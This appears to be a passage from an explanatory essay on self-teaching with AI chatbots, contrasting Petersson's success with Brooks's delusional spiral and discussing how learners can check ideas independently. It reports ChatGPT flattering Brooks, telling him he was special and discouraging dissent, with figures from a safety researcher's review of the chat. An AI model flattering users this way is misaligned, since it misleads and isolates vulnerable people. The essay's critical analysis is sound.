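Most of his early checks failed because they were not independent of the conversation, or because the people he asked could not judge the theory. His friends saw what ChatGPT had written. ChatGPT also had him run programs, but he had no training in computing and did not know what they did, so he learned far less from running code than Petersson did. The experts could have judged the theory, but they did not reply, and he could take their silence as a sign for or against it.

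Brooks's brother gave him an independent warning, which failed for a different reason. ChatGPT told Brooks that "not everyone is ready to glimpse what's under the veil", which was, in Nguyen's terms, the beginning of an echo chamber. A tutor that flatters a learner about her theory gives her a reason to dismiss anyone who disagrees.

According to the *Times* passage that Longreads reprints, Gemini succeeded because it received the whole fantastic story in one message, whereas ChatGPT had built it up piece by piece. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini had not helped build the story the first time either. Brooks realised that his earlier prompts had been leading, which fits Leung and Urminsky's experiments on slanted questions, although two conversations are too few to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

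Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later ran the company's safety tools on more than 200 of ChatGPT's messages from the chat. ChatGPT had agreed unwaveringly in 86 per cent of them and told Brooks he was special in 91 per cent. Brooks is suing OpenAI, so he has an interest in how people see the case, but his account is much easier to check than most memories because the chat log survives. OpenAI called the experience "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". Brooks was using GPT-4o, and OpenAI designed its successor, GPT-5, to flatter less. Milton links the spiral to an update that let ChatGPT remember earlier chats. Tests have since shown that such context can make models more agreeable, but nobody can tell from one case what would have happened without the update.

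### What two cases can establish

A single case can show that something is possible or that a general rule is false. Petersson's case shows that a person without a school certificate can reach a research job at a leading laboratory with ChatGPT as one of his teachers. Brooks's case shows that staying curious and repeatedly asking whether the answer is right does not always keep a learner safe.

Neither case shows how often such outcomes occur. Reporters chose both men because their stories were unusual, and nobody has counted the people who tried Petersson's method and gave up, or who asked about pi and stopped there. By January 2026 Brooks was helping to run a support group with more than 200 members, many with similar experiences. Estimating the risk from that number would require knowing how many people have long conversations about their own theories.

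The two men also had different knowledge, goals and audience sizes, so outside checking may not explain why their experiences differed. It is still the most likely explanation of how Brooks got out, since nothing in his conversation with ChatGPT had helped.

### Checks that can fail

Checking an idea is useful only if a wrong idea would get a different result. Suppose that one in a hundred amateur theories in economics is sound, and the bookkeeper has a theory. A flattering assistant praises 95 per cent of sound theories and 86 per cent of unsound ones. Its praise raises the probability that hers is sound from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, so she has learnt almost nothing. Approval from an economist who approves 95 per cent of sound theories but only 5 per cent of unsound ones would raise it to about 16 per cent. Asking the assistant another 20 times in the same conversation adds little, because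 each reply builds on the earlier ones.

Most of her questions about inflation are more ordinary than that and don't need an economist. She could open a new chat with memory off, describe the explanation without saying whose it is, and ask what is wrong with it. That removes some of the pressure to agree, though a second assistant may share the first one's errors. For a claim that matters to her, she can choose a figure that could contradict it and decide what result would change her mind before she looks it up.

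Other people are the more demanding check, but most self-taught learners have to make a special effort to find them. An evening class or online forum would do if someone there knows the subject and has no reason to soften their criticism. A learner could also ask that person which topics she seems to have missed, because she can't find that out from her own chat history.
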